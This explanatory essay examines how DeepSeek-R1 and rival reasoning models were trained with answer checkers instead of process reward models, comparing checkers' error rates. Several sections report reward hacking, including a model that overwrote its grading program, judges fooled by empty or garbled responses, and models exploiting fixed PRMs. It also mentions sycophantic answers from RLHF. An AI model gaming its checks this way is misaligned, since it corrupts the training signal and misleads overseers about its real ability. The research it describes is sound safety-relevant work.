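R1-Zero was nearly as good as R1 at mathematics and science, and did better on two of the tests. The learned reward models in the fourth stage therefore cannot explain R1's mathematical skill. R1-Zero was much worse than R1 at following instructions and answering general requests, where no simple answer key exists.

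Programming improved a good deal after R1-Zero, so the later stages could have mattered more there. R1-Zero scored 17.1% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench. R1 scored 23.2% after training on better starting examples, 30.4% after another round of rule-based training, 33.2% after imitating selected solutions, and 34.4% after the last stage. Most of the improvement came before that last stage, which was the only one to use learned reward models. It added 1.2 percentage points and also included more rule-based training.

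### Smaller base models

DeepSeek first tried this reinforcement learning recipe on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that their outputs became longer but also more repetitive. The gains appeared only when DeepSeek used models with 32 billion parameters or more.

A later trial did work with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so size isn't the whole explanation. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, and so could not have been trained on the output of OpenAI's reasoning models. The trial suggests that a small model can benefit if it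 already knows enough mathematics to get some answers right.

DeepSeek also compared two ways to train Qwen2.5-32B, another Alibaba model. The first was reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 updates. The second was distillation, in which the model learned to imitate the 800,000 samples from R1's third stage.

| Test (%) | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
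|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by more than 25 percentage points on AIME. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, which had to exist before any model could imitate it. DeepSeek concluded that improving a small model takes less compute with distillation, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

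R1-Zero therefore shows only that an answer checker was enough for a strong base model, though that still refutes the claim that verifiers from oversight research were necessary. A step-level verifier might have helped a weaker model more, because it could give partial credit to a promising attempt even when all 16 answers were wrong. GRPO with an answer checker provides no training signal in that case. Once a strong reasoning model exists, however, developers of small models can train them on its solutions without using a reward.

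### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek did try a process reward model (PRM) in the early stages of the project. In a list of unsuccessful attempts, *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why the approach fell short:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step.
2. It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
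3. A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

Lightman and colleagues labelled the steps of a solution only up to the first mistake. This rule would suit R1-Zero badly, because its longer outputs often include a mistake that the model later corrects. A verifier trained on such labels could penalise catching errors, which seems to be one of the habits that made R1-Zero better.

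The scale of the training supports the complaint about labels. In the 32-billion-parameter trial, each update used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, so 10,000 updates involved more than five million outputs. Human labellers for OpenAI's PRM800K dataset had labelled 75,000 solutions. A PRM doesn't need human labels for every output it scores, but the outputs change as the model learns, so labels on old ones become less useful.

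DeepSeek's claim about reward hacking is the strongest of the three and has the least support. DeepSeek cites a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on what happens when a system optimises too hard against a reward model. Elsewhere in the report, DeepSeek says only that learned reward models "may suffer from reward hacking". It also reports its own case, in which a reward kept rising while programming performance fell, but that reward came from a model of helpfulness, not a PRM.

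DeepSeek gives no scores for its PRM trials in this account and does not name the models it used, so readers can't tell whether the PRM failed to improve reasoning or improved it too little to be worth using. The team's conclusion suggests the second. It found that PRMs were good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but that their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation they required. That fits the 2023 results on choosing among answers.

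Two of R1's core contributors, Peiyi Wang and Zhihong Shao, had worked on Math-Shepherd, the method for labelling steps automatically. The first version of the R1 report lists it among the team's earlier work, and says that such work had depended heavily on supervised data that took a long time to gather. So DeepSeek had built and tested step-level verifiers before dropping them, which makes its judgement more credible than if it had never tried them. R1's developers had also learned from verifier research, even though they did not use a PRM in the final training.

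### The failed tree search

DeepSeek's other unsuccessful attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in the Go program AlphaGo. A tree search explores different continuations of a partial solution and spends more effort on the promising ones. DeepSeek prompted its model to divide solutions into marked steps and guided the search with a value model, a network that estimates how promising a partial solution is. It then trained the language model and the value model on the questions and answers from the search, and planned to repeat the cycle so that the two models would improve each other.

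The first obstacle was that a text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position. DeepSeek capped how far the search could expand each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its errors made the search's results worse. Search with an already trained value model could still improve answers when the system was in use, but DeepSeek couldn't get the cycle of self-improvement to work.

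The PRM, the value model and the critic that GRPO leaves out all have to evaluate unfinished reasoning. R1-Zero's training avoided this by checking the final answer instead.

DeepSeek writes that its failures with PRMs and tree search do not show that these approaches are "incapable of developing effective reasoning models". Reinforcement learning with simple rules had also failed at first, on the 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models. If DeepSeek tested PRMs and tree search only on models of that size, the results might have been different on V3-Base.

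### What DeepSeek says about verifiers

DeepSeek's expanded report lists "the importance of verifiers" among its main findings. The team writes that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on a reliable reward signal. It names two sources that had resisted reward hacking in its experiments: fixed rules, and language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. The team uses "verifiers" in the broad sense here, so the finding doesn't contradict its decision to drop PRMs.

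Both methods need a correct answer or a test to check against. DeepSeek found that using a language model to compare answers worked best when the correct answer was a phrase or a single sentence. The approach did not extend well to long-form writing and other open-ended tasks, where correctness depends partly on judgement. For these tasks the team relied more on supervised examples, and it warned that reinforcement learning alone could lead to reward hacking when a task has no clear measure of success.

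## Did other laboratories find the same method independently?

DeepSeek's results come from one company and mostly from one base model. If other laboratories got similar results with a similar reward, R1's success would be harder to attribute to something peculiar to DeepSeek's model or data. Their results might also offer clues about o1, which OpenAI has described only in outline. These results would be stronger evidence if the laboratories arrived at the method independently rather than by following one another.

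### Tülu 3 gives the method a name

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published an account of training with an answer checker two months before DeepSeek released R1. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this method RLVR. They kept the usual set-up for learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a program that checked answers. The model earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and it lost 10 points if it hit the length limit before finishing.

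The team used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the other half were instructions with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

Tülu 3 was not a reasoning model. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1, had it imitate worked examples, trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and used RLVR only as a final stage. That stage improved mathematics scores modestly:

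| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K before RLVR (%) | GSM8K after (%) | MATH before RLVR (%) | MATH after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 84.3 | 87.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 70 billion | 93.5 | 93.5 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405 billion | 94.2 | 95.5 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

RLVR raised the largest model's MATH score by 7.4 percentage points, but part of that gain made up for the preference training, which had just lowered the score from 63.4%.

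Its RLVR run took 46 hours on 256 chips, or nearly 12,000 chip-hours. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 chip-hours, on different hardware. DeepSeek also let its model write much longer answers, whereas the 70-billion-parameter Tülu run capped answers at 2,048 tokens. The same kind of reward produced a slightly better chat model in one case and a reasoning model in the other, so the reward alone can't explain R1.

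Lambert and his colleagues also tested whether a preference reward model could help. When they added its scores to the checker's, the language model did worse on GSM8K than with the checker alone, and its average across all tests became noisier. They trained with PPO, which needs a critic, and the best critic started as a copy of a reward model. A reward model therefore contributed to Tülu 3's training, although it never set the reward. It had learned general preferences, not whether solutions were correct, so these experiments don't show how an outcome or process reward model would have done.

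Training too hard on one target was still a risk with a fixed rule. As the model moved further from its starting point, its average score usually fell. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests. The released version scored 87.6% on GSM8K.

The idea behind RLVR is older than its name. Lambert and colleagues described RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods in which models learned from their own successful solutions or from the results of running their code. They also credited earlier work that used the same kind of reward only for mathematics.

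### Kimi k1.5 arrives on the same day as R1

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported a reward based on whether the final result was right. Test cases checked the code, and a trained model compared mathematics answers with known ones. The team used no process reward model (PRM), tree search or value network. The model scored 77.5 on AIME, compared with 74.4 for o1.

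Moonshot and DeepSeek both rewarded results instead of steps, and both trained without a critic. Neither could have taken these choices from the other's report, although researchers may hear about a competitor's work before it is published. Kimi Team also remarked that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results, which is consistent with Tülu 3's modest gains.

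Anything published after that day could draw on DeepSeek's account, including Alibaba's March 2025 post on its reasoning model QwQ-32B and open projects such as Logic-RL and SimpleRL-Zoo. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) cites both projects, and Logic-RL's full title includes the phrase "rule-based reinforcement learning". Such projects can test whether the method works on other base models, but they can't show that anyone else would have discovered it.

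### What OpenAI has said about o1 and o3

In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk given three weeks after the release of o1-preview, three of the model's developers explained why they had turned to reinforcement learning. Giambattista Parascandolo recalled experiments in 2021 in which he asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46. When he asked it to think about the problem first, it multiplied each number of bags by 7 and got the correct total of 322.

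Prompts like this didn't work reliably, and the models couldn't keep reasoning for long. OpenAI also had few examples of long reasoning for a model to imitate, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo said the solution was to have the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

His colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said that several habits emerged from this training, including correcting mistakes, changing strategy when one approach failed and breaking hard problems into smaller ones. He added that performance kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later reported much the same about R1-Zero. However, Parascandolo remembered only a gradual improvement in how o1 used its thinking time, with no single breakthrough during its development.

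The audience asked about the method several times and learned little. When one person asked whether changes in the training data could explain the improvement, Parascandolo replied that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm. But "algorithm" could include the source of the reward as well as the rule for updating the model. Someone else suggested that o1 was good only at mathematics because its reward model had focused on mathematics. The speakers disputed that o1 was good only at mathematics but didn't comment on the reward model, so the exchange doesn't show whether o1 had one. When asked about failed experiments, they said there had probably been hundreds but named none.

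El-Kishky said that reasoning made no difference or slightly worsened results on some tests, including personal writing and text editing. R1-Zero showed a similar pattern. The pattern is consistent with training with an answer checker, but a learned verifier trained on mathematics, like the one OpenAI built in 2023, could also produce it.

In the o1 system card, a safety report from December 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed the sources of o1's earlier training data as public data, data from commercial partners and datasets made in-house. In a passage on deception, it said o1 might learn to give overly agreeable answers during the "RLHF alignment step". OpenAI therefore seems to have used human preferences to shape how o1 treats its users, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of training R1. These details don't show where the reward for o1's reasoning came from.

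OpenAI (2025) launched its next model, o3, in April 2025 and reported that large-scale reinforcement learning showed the same trend as pretraining, "more compute = better performance". The company had increased training compute by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. It also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and Python.

OpenAI did not name the source of the reward for reasoning in any of these accounts of training. Steady improvement with more computing power would be easy to explain if the reward came from answer keys and test cases, since these stay equally accurate however much the model changes. A learned verifier may need retraining as the model learns to exploit its weaknesses, which was one of DeepSeek's complaints about PRMs. But OpenAI had the money, staff and labelled data to keep retraining a verifier if it thought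 the results justified it.

Hunter Lightman and Vineet Kosaraju, who worked on the 2023 PRM, are on OpenAI's list of contributors to o3 and the smaller o4-mini, so some of the people who knew most about step-level verifiers were still involved in OpenAI's reasoning models two years later. This is only weak evidence that those models were trained with step-level verifiers, because researchers often change methods. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, a service for adapting its models to particular tasks, used "graders" to reward correct answers. That is also weak evidence that OpenAI trained its own models this way, because a company can offer its customers a simpler procedure than it uses itself.

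The table sets these accounts beside DeepSeek's.

| Model | First release | Reward for reasoning | Learned judges reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | Not named | OpenAI mentions an RLHF step for alignment |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Programs that check answers and instructions | A reward model provided the starting point for the critic |
| Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | Correct final answer, or passing test cases for code | A trained model compared mathematics answers with known ones |
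| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | Correct final answer or passing tests, plus format | None in the reward |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | As for R1-Zero, plus consistent language | Preference reward models for general tasks in the last stage |
| o3 | April 2025 | Not named | None named at launch |

### What outsiders guessed before R1

OpenAI hid o1's training method and full chain of thought, so outsiders had to work from short descriptions and a few published examples. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one attempt to reconstruct the method. The group, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began when OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and the paper covers its first four weeks of work.

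In its main attempt, the group worked on a PRM to judge individual steps, built a tree of possible reasoning paths for each problem, and turned the tree into one long solution that kept the wrong turns and the corrections. A model then learned to imitate these solutions. The group called this "journey learning", as opposed to "shortcut learning" from solutions that go straight to the answer. With only 327 training examples, journey learning beat the usual approach by about 8% on MATH. The group also used PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of step labels, to prepare one of its two starting models.

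Qin and colleagues believed journey learning was the most important part of o1 that they had worked out. They were largely right about the behaviour, since o1 does try ideas, notice errors and go back. But they taught their model this behaviour by imitation, whereas R1-Zero developed similar habits without examples to copy.

Their guess followed from published research. They cited Lightman and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues in their review of earlier work, and described PRMs and tree search as ways to improve both training and the search for answers. DeepSeek had also tried both approaches before dropping them. But the guess is poor evidence that o1 used a PRM, because the group had no inside knowledge of o1. Whatever OpenAI did, many outsiders who read the same papers on verifiers would suspect that o1 used one.

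By January 2025, attempts to reproduce o1 had been moving strongly away from explicit search, Lambert wrote in Interconnects. He thought o1 was a language model whose new behaviour came from a lot of reinforcement learning. Rumours had already suggested that OpenAI applied reinforcement learning without first training the model on examples, as DeepSeek later did with R1-Zero. Lambert also complained that researchers had been relying on "potentially misleading blog posts" until DeepSeek's report.

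### How independent were the laboratories?

DeepSeek and Moonshot chose their rewards fairly independently of each other, since they published on the same day, but neither was independent of OpenAI. Four months before publishing, both already knew that a language model could learn to reason at length and that this greatly improved its mathematics. They also knew that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and Kimi Team cited OpenAI for the approach.

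OpenAI had shown that some version of the approach would work. That knowledge was valuable to a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on reinforcement learning, because the attempt might fail, as DeepSeek's first attempts on smaller models did. Lambert drew a similar lesson in Interconnects, writing that new technical recipes rarely protect a company for long because a proof of concept or a leak usually spreads the knowledge.

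Other laboratories knew that o1 existed, but OpenAI hadn't published what it rewarded in training. The best-known work on verifiers for mathematics, some of it by OpenAI, favoured judging each step of a solution. DeepSeek and Moonshot both chose to reward final results instead. Their choice of reward is therefore better evidence of independent judgement than their decision to use reinforcement learning.

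Other laboratories may also have learned from OpenAI through their training data. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it didn't include them on purpose. The data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released, so these answers came from ordinary chat models. They could have taught the base model to set out a solution step by step, but they couldn't have included o1's long chains of thought. DeepSeek's trial with Qwen2-Math-7B also suggests that the method doesn't require copying another company's reasoning model.

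The laboratories also shared a published literature. Rewarding a model for correct answers was already a known technique, and Interconnects described the early stages of R1's training as larger versions of ideas that were already widely discussed. Tülu 3's code and data had been public for two months when R1 was released. The 2022 experiments by Uesato and colleagues, which included training with an answer key, were partly safety research. So even a laboratory that never built a learned verifier could have learned something about outcome rewards from oversight research.

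Several laboratories did have to test for themselves whether a simple reward worked on their own models, so their agreement is informative despite their shared background. DeepSeek and Moonshot used different base models, trained them separately, and both matched o1 in mathematics without a PRM. Tülu 3 improved less, but it used a third family of models and PPO instead of GRPO. DeepSeek's result is therefore unlikely to have depended on one unusual base model or on a detail of its algorithm. This makes the case against the claim of necessity stronger than it would be with R1 alone.

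This evidence may be skewed by what laboratories choose to publish. One that had got a PRM to work well at large scale might have kept it secret for commercial reasons. DeepSeek was unusual in publishing a list of its failed attempts. A few published successes with simple rewards show that such rewards can work, but not how common they were among companies that published nothing.

The same evidence is a much weaker guide to how OpenAI trained o1. Kimi k1.5 scored about as well as o1 on AIME, but models trained quite differently can reach similar scores. OpenAI also faced a harder problem than its followers, because it had to find a method that worked before anyone had shown that one existed. It might have started with the learned verifiers it already had and used them in o1 even if an answer checker would have been enough. It might equally have found out early that the checker was better.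 Other companies' reports don't show which happened, so whether OpenAI used learned verifiers to train o1 remains an open question.

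## Is a rule-based answer checker a verifier?

R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 learned to reason without a process reward model, but R1-Zero's training could not have worked without a program to check its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists "a reliable verifier" in its conclusion as one of three keys to the result, along with hard questions and enough computing power. The claim that R1 needed no verifier is therefore true only if "verifier" means a learned one.

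Many checkers also combine programs with trained models, so the two categories overlap. The table orders the main kinds of checker by how much of their judgement is learned.

| Kind of checker | Needed beforehand | Learned part | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String or symbolic matching | A known answer | None | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | Test cases | None, unless a model writes the tests | Accepts wrong programs that the tests miss |
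| Formal proof checker | A formal statement of the problem | None, unless a model translates the problem | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Reference-based judge | A known answer | The comparison with that answer | Accepts wrong or even empty responses |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | Training solutions marked right or wrong | The whole judgement | Scores a wrong solution highly |
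| Process reward model (PRM) | Training solutions with labels on steps | The judgement of every step | Rewards steps that only look sound |

A reference-based judge needs a known answer to every question it grades. An ORM or PRM needs labels during training, but it can then score solutions to problems nobody has solved.

### Matching answers

The simplest checker compares two strings of text, so it treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Better checkers use algebra software, which can recognise that a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2) are equivalent. DeepSeek used one such program, SymPy, to compare mathematical expressions when it selected starting examples for R1.

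A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the precision and recall of three widely used mathematics checkers. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label them, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its labels closely matched human ones. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, precision was above 99% but recall averaged only 86%, so the checkers rejected about one right answer in seven. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four datasets and below 60% on general science, where a checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Recall was also lower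 for stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a false-negative figure of over 38% for another mathematics dataset. This figure cannot be compared directly with one in seven because it has a different denominator. It is the share of 226,000 rejected responses that were correct, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of checker errors.

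A rule-based checker's accuracy depends heavily on how developers configure it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

Training can still succeed with such a checker. Suppose it accepts a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₋ of right ones, at random. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer then shrinks from 1 to

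J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

With 14% false negatives and almost no false positives, J is about 0.86, and the model should still learn, only more slowly. One experiment in the review trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, so that right answers earned nothing and wrong ones earned the reward. Its score on a set of MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, so tolerance for wrong rewards varies by model.

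### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

The 22,000 science questions in R1's training data were all multiple-choice, with four to eight options, and the model earned the reward for picking the right one. A random guess would therefore earn the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

If a model guesses on a four-option question it can't solve, about four of 16 attempts will be right by luck. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the model had worked out the answer in those four attempts. If the question asked for a number instead, all 16 attempts would probably fail, and the correctness reward would provide no training signal.

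Suppose the model solves a question in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. It earns the reward in 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% of attempts, and more than two thirds of those rewards come from guesses. On hard questions, most of the reasoning that training strengthens may have had nothing to do with the answer.

Rewarding lucky guesses does less damage than it might seem, because they follow good and bad reasoning alike, so their effects should largely cancel out over many questions. With four options, a model that knows the answer gets an average reward of 1 and a guesser gets 0.25. The difference, which is in effect J, is 0.75, and it rises to 0.875 with eight options. But the reward favours guessing over admitting ignorance, since a response that declines to choose gets 0.

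If the developer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers, a lucky guess is also a false positive, and even perfect answer matching would not catch it.

Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions because models can guess the answers. For the other questions, the team asked a model to answer without any reasoning and dropped any question the model got right within eight tries. Under this test, random guessing would get a four-option question dropped about 90% of the time.

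### Tests for programs

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. Unlike answer matching, which tends to reject correct answers, they tend to accept wrong programs, because a wrong program passes if no test exposes its mistake.

Programming sites often keep their tests private, so developers get language models to write new ones. DeepSeek did this for 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. Its earlier model DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

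Kimi Team also had a model generate 50 tests for each problem and ran ten correct submissions on them. The team kept a test if at least seven submissions gave matching results, and kept a problem if at least nine submissions passed all the remaining tests. Of 1,000 contest problems, 323 entered the training set. This procedure removes bad tests, but the team describes no step like DeepSeek's for making sure that wrong programs fail.

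In both cases a program decided whether an answer passed, using a test that a learned model had helped create. People had supplied correct submissions, which limited the model's mistakes. Without such submissions, model-written tests can be poor. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of software repair in which 61.9% of model-written tests were defective and rejected the correct fix.

Tests written by people also miss mistakes. In the same study, an automated attacker looked for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried. Because the attacker searched for such fixes deliberately, this figure measures the share of tasks a model could exploit, not how often an ordinary attempt passes despite being wrong.

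The effect on training depends on whether the model learns to exploit the gap. In one experiment in the review, known holes in the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed. In another, a small model that could overwrite its grading program ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. A fixed rule therefore does not always prevent reward hacking, especially if the model can access the checker itself.

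### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Developers can turn this into a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise.

The kernel needs a formal statement of the problem but, unlike an answer checker, doesn't need a known solution. It is therefore the only purely programmatic checker in the table that can judge a solution to an open problem, and it could supply a reward for the kind of proofs that DeepSeek left out.

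The weak point is the statement being proved, which may be translated incorrectly. Suppose a translator accidentally writes a theorem about every number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of almost any claim about such numbers. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five sets of formal problems found 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them proven mechanically. Some statements likewise applied to no cases, and others were impossible to prove.

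If a language model translates an answer into a formal statement, the kernel can verify only the statement the model wrote. One system in the review translated answers this way before trying to prove them. Its proofs were valid, but only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Translating a whole written solution is harder still. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had a language model convert ordinary solutions into Coq, another proof language. This method correctly judged whether a solution contained errors in only 2.2% to 6.8% of cases. A model that read the solutions and judged them step by step was correct in about 90%. The experiment dates from May 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well newer models translate.

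### Judges with an answer key

A reference-based judge is a language model that is given the question, the known answer and the response, and labels the response correct or incorrect. DeepSeek used its chat model V3 this way when it selected the examples for R1's third training stage. It instructed V3 to write an analysis before giving a verdict, and to accept a response only if both the reasoning and the conclusion agreed with the reference.

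So a learned judge had a limited role in training R1. It chose some of the solutions that R1 imitated, but R1-Zero's reward did not use it.

Kimi Team used a learned judge in the reward for mathematics. The team trained two versions, each on about 800,000 examples. One read the question, reference answer and response and produced a single score. The other wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second about 98.5%, so the team used the second to train Kimi k1.5.

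Accuracy in a spot check doesn't show whether a judge will stay accurate in training. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge that classified fixed responses better than the model it was built from. When they used it as part of the reward, the model in training learned to produce responses that the judge wrongly marked as correct, and the reward rose without a matching rise in correct answers.

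They then tried to fool a range of judges with empty characters and garbled text. Judges that wrote an analysis were easy to fool, much more so than those that gave a verdict directly. The extra reasoning that made Kimi Team's judge more accurate might therefore also have made it easier for the model to exploit. Kimi k1.5's strong scores on independent tests suggest that any such exploitation was not severe.

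Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon, and a training run in which 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Larger judges were not reliably safer. DeepSeek found reference-based judges robust in its own experiments, but these later results show that not every judge is.

Huang and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods. A rule-based checker marked each response first, and a small language model looked again only at the ones it rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without this second look:

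| Training | Average score on six mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 |
| Rule-based checker | 55.0 |
| Rule-based checker, then a language model | 57.3 |

The learned judge added 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter. The gap persisted with further training, so more computing power did not make up for the rule-based checker's false negatives. Still, the rule-based checker alone accounted for 14 of the 16.3 points gained.

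### Checking steps by program

ORMs and PRMs can judge a solution without a reference answer because they learn from labelled solutions, but those labels can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are faulty, citing the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) tries to check intermediate steps without learning to judge them. It builds a program out of ten small components and leaves the main language model unchanged. Each component has a contract, a set of conditions that its output must meet. For example, the contract for a step that calls a piece of software can require that the software exists and that the inputs are of the right type. A broken contract shows where the failure occurred, which an outcome reward can't do.

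Bhat contrasts this with a PRM, which predicts whether a step is sound and can be fooled. The contrast is only partly justified. Six of the ten components contain small trained models, and Bhat acknowledges that meeting a contract doesn't prove such a component's output is correct. The method also requires steps that a program can check, so Bhat excludes tasks such as summarising. R1's chains of thought are ordinary prose with false starts and aren't divided into typed pieces.

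Bhat reports that models of about 30 billion parameters scored 27.8 points higher on average with this method than with reinforcement learning on a matched budget. The tests covered programming and customer-service dialogues. Bhat works at the company CoreThink AI, and the results are self-reported.

Zhou and Zhang had tried something similar for mathematics. In their system, a language model translates each step of a solution into a simple formal language, and a second model checks the steps using SymPy and a logic solver. On a test of finding errors in solutions, the system scored 74.1 on average against 78.3 for a trained PRM, though it did slightly better on one set of olympiad problems. It needed no training of its own, but it relied on language models to translate the steps and weigh the results.

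### Do these checkers owe anything to oversight research?

On one view, the checkers behind R1-Zero came from ordinary practice in education and software, and would have existed without any safety research. Teachers marked sums against answer keys, and programmers ran tests, long before anyone trained a verifier. Oversight research is about work that people can't easily check, whereas an answer key exists only because somebody already has the answer. DeepSeek credits Junxiao Song, who also proposed GRPO, with introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics.

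The case that reasoning models needed verifiers from oversight research is stronger for Kimi k1.5. Kimi Team cited two papers from 2024 when it explained why it let its judge reason in writing. In one of them, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to help people find mistakes in code written by AI, which is scalable oversight in the ordinary sense. The team also cited research on reward hacking, a long-standing subject in AI safety, when it explained why it removed questions whose answers were easy to guess.

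Kimi's judge seems to draw on oversight research, but only a little. McAleese and colleagues' models had to find mistakes that nobody had pointed out, while Kimi's judge only had to tell whether two answers matched. By 2024, researchers knew that language models often do better when they reason before answering, so a company could have tried this on a judge without reading any work on oversight. Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a simple rule would have given most of the benefit, at least for a small model.

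DeepSeek expects reinforcement learning to succeed on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard the task is for people. Oversight research would matter more for tasks without a known answer, because developers need a way to judge responses to them without an answer key, and oversight researchers had been trying to build one.

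## Do process rewards add anything to outcome rewards?

R1-Zero learned to reason using rewards from a program that checked its final answers, so process rewards were not necessary on tasks that a program can check. They might still help by making training faster, or by giving a model something to learn from on questions it always gets wrong. Several research groups have since tested this by training the same model with and without process rewards, mostly on mathematics and with models far smaller than R1.

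### One bit for thousands of tokens

An answer checker returns one bit of information per solution. In a 5,000-token solution, GRPO uses that bit to reward every step equally, including those that didn't help solve the problem, so the model may need many attempts to learn which steps help.

The model also learns nothing from the outcome reward when all G attempts at a question get the same mark. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of questions in MATH and 82.9% in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO through the training questions lowered these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model still failed every attempt on 77.5% of the harder questions after training.

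In principle a process reward model (PRM) could help with both problems, because it scores each step separately.

### How models exploit a fixed PRM

During training, the model's solutions become less like those the PRM learned from, and the model learns to produce more of any that the PRM overrates. DeepSeek cited this kind of reward hacking as a reason for dropping PRMs but published no figures.

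Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, measured how the accuracy of process reward models (PRMs) changed as the language model trained. They paired right solutions with wrong ones and checked how well a PRM told them apart. A PRM that they left fixed was accurate at first and got steadily worse, while PRMs that they kept retraining on the language model's latest solutions became more accurate.

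*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the same problem in models that carry out tasks over several actions. The process reward kept rising while the share of tasks the model completed peaked and then fell. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data did not help, because their scores all rose together.

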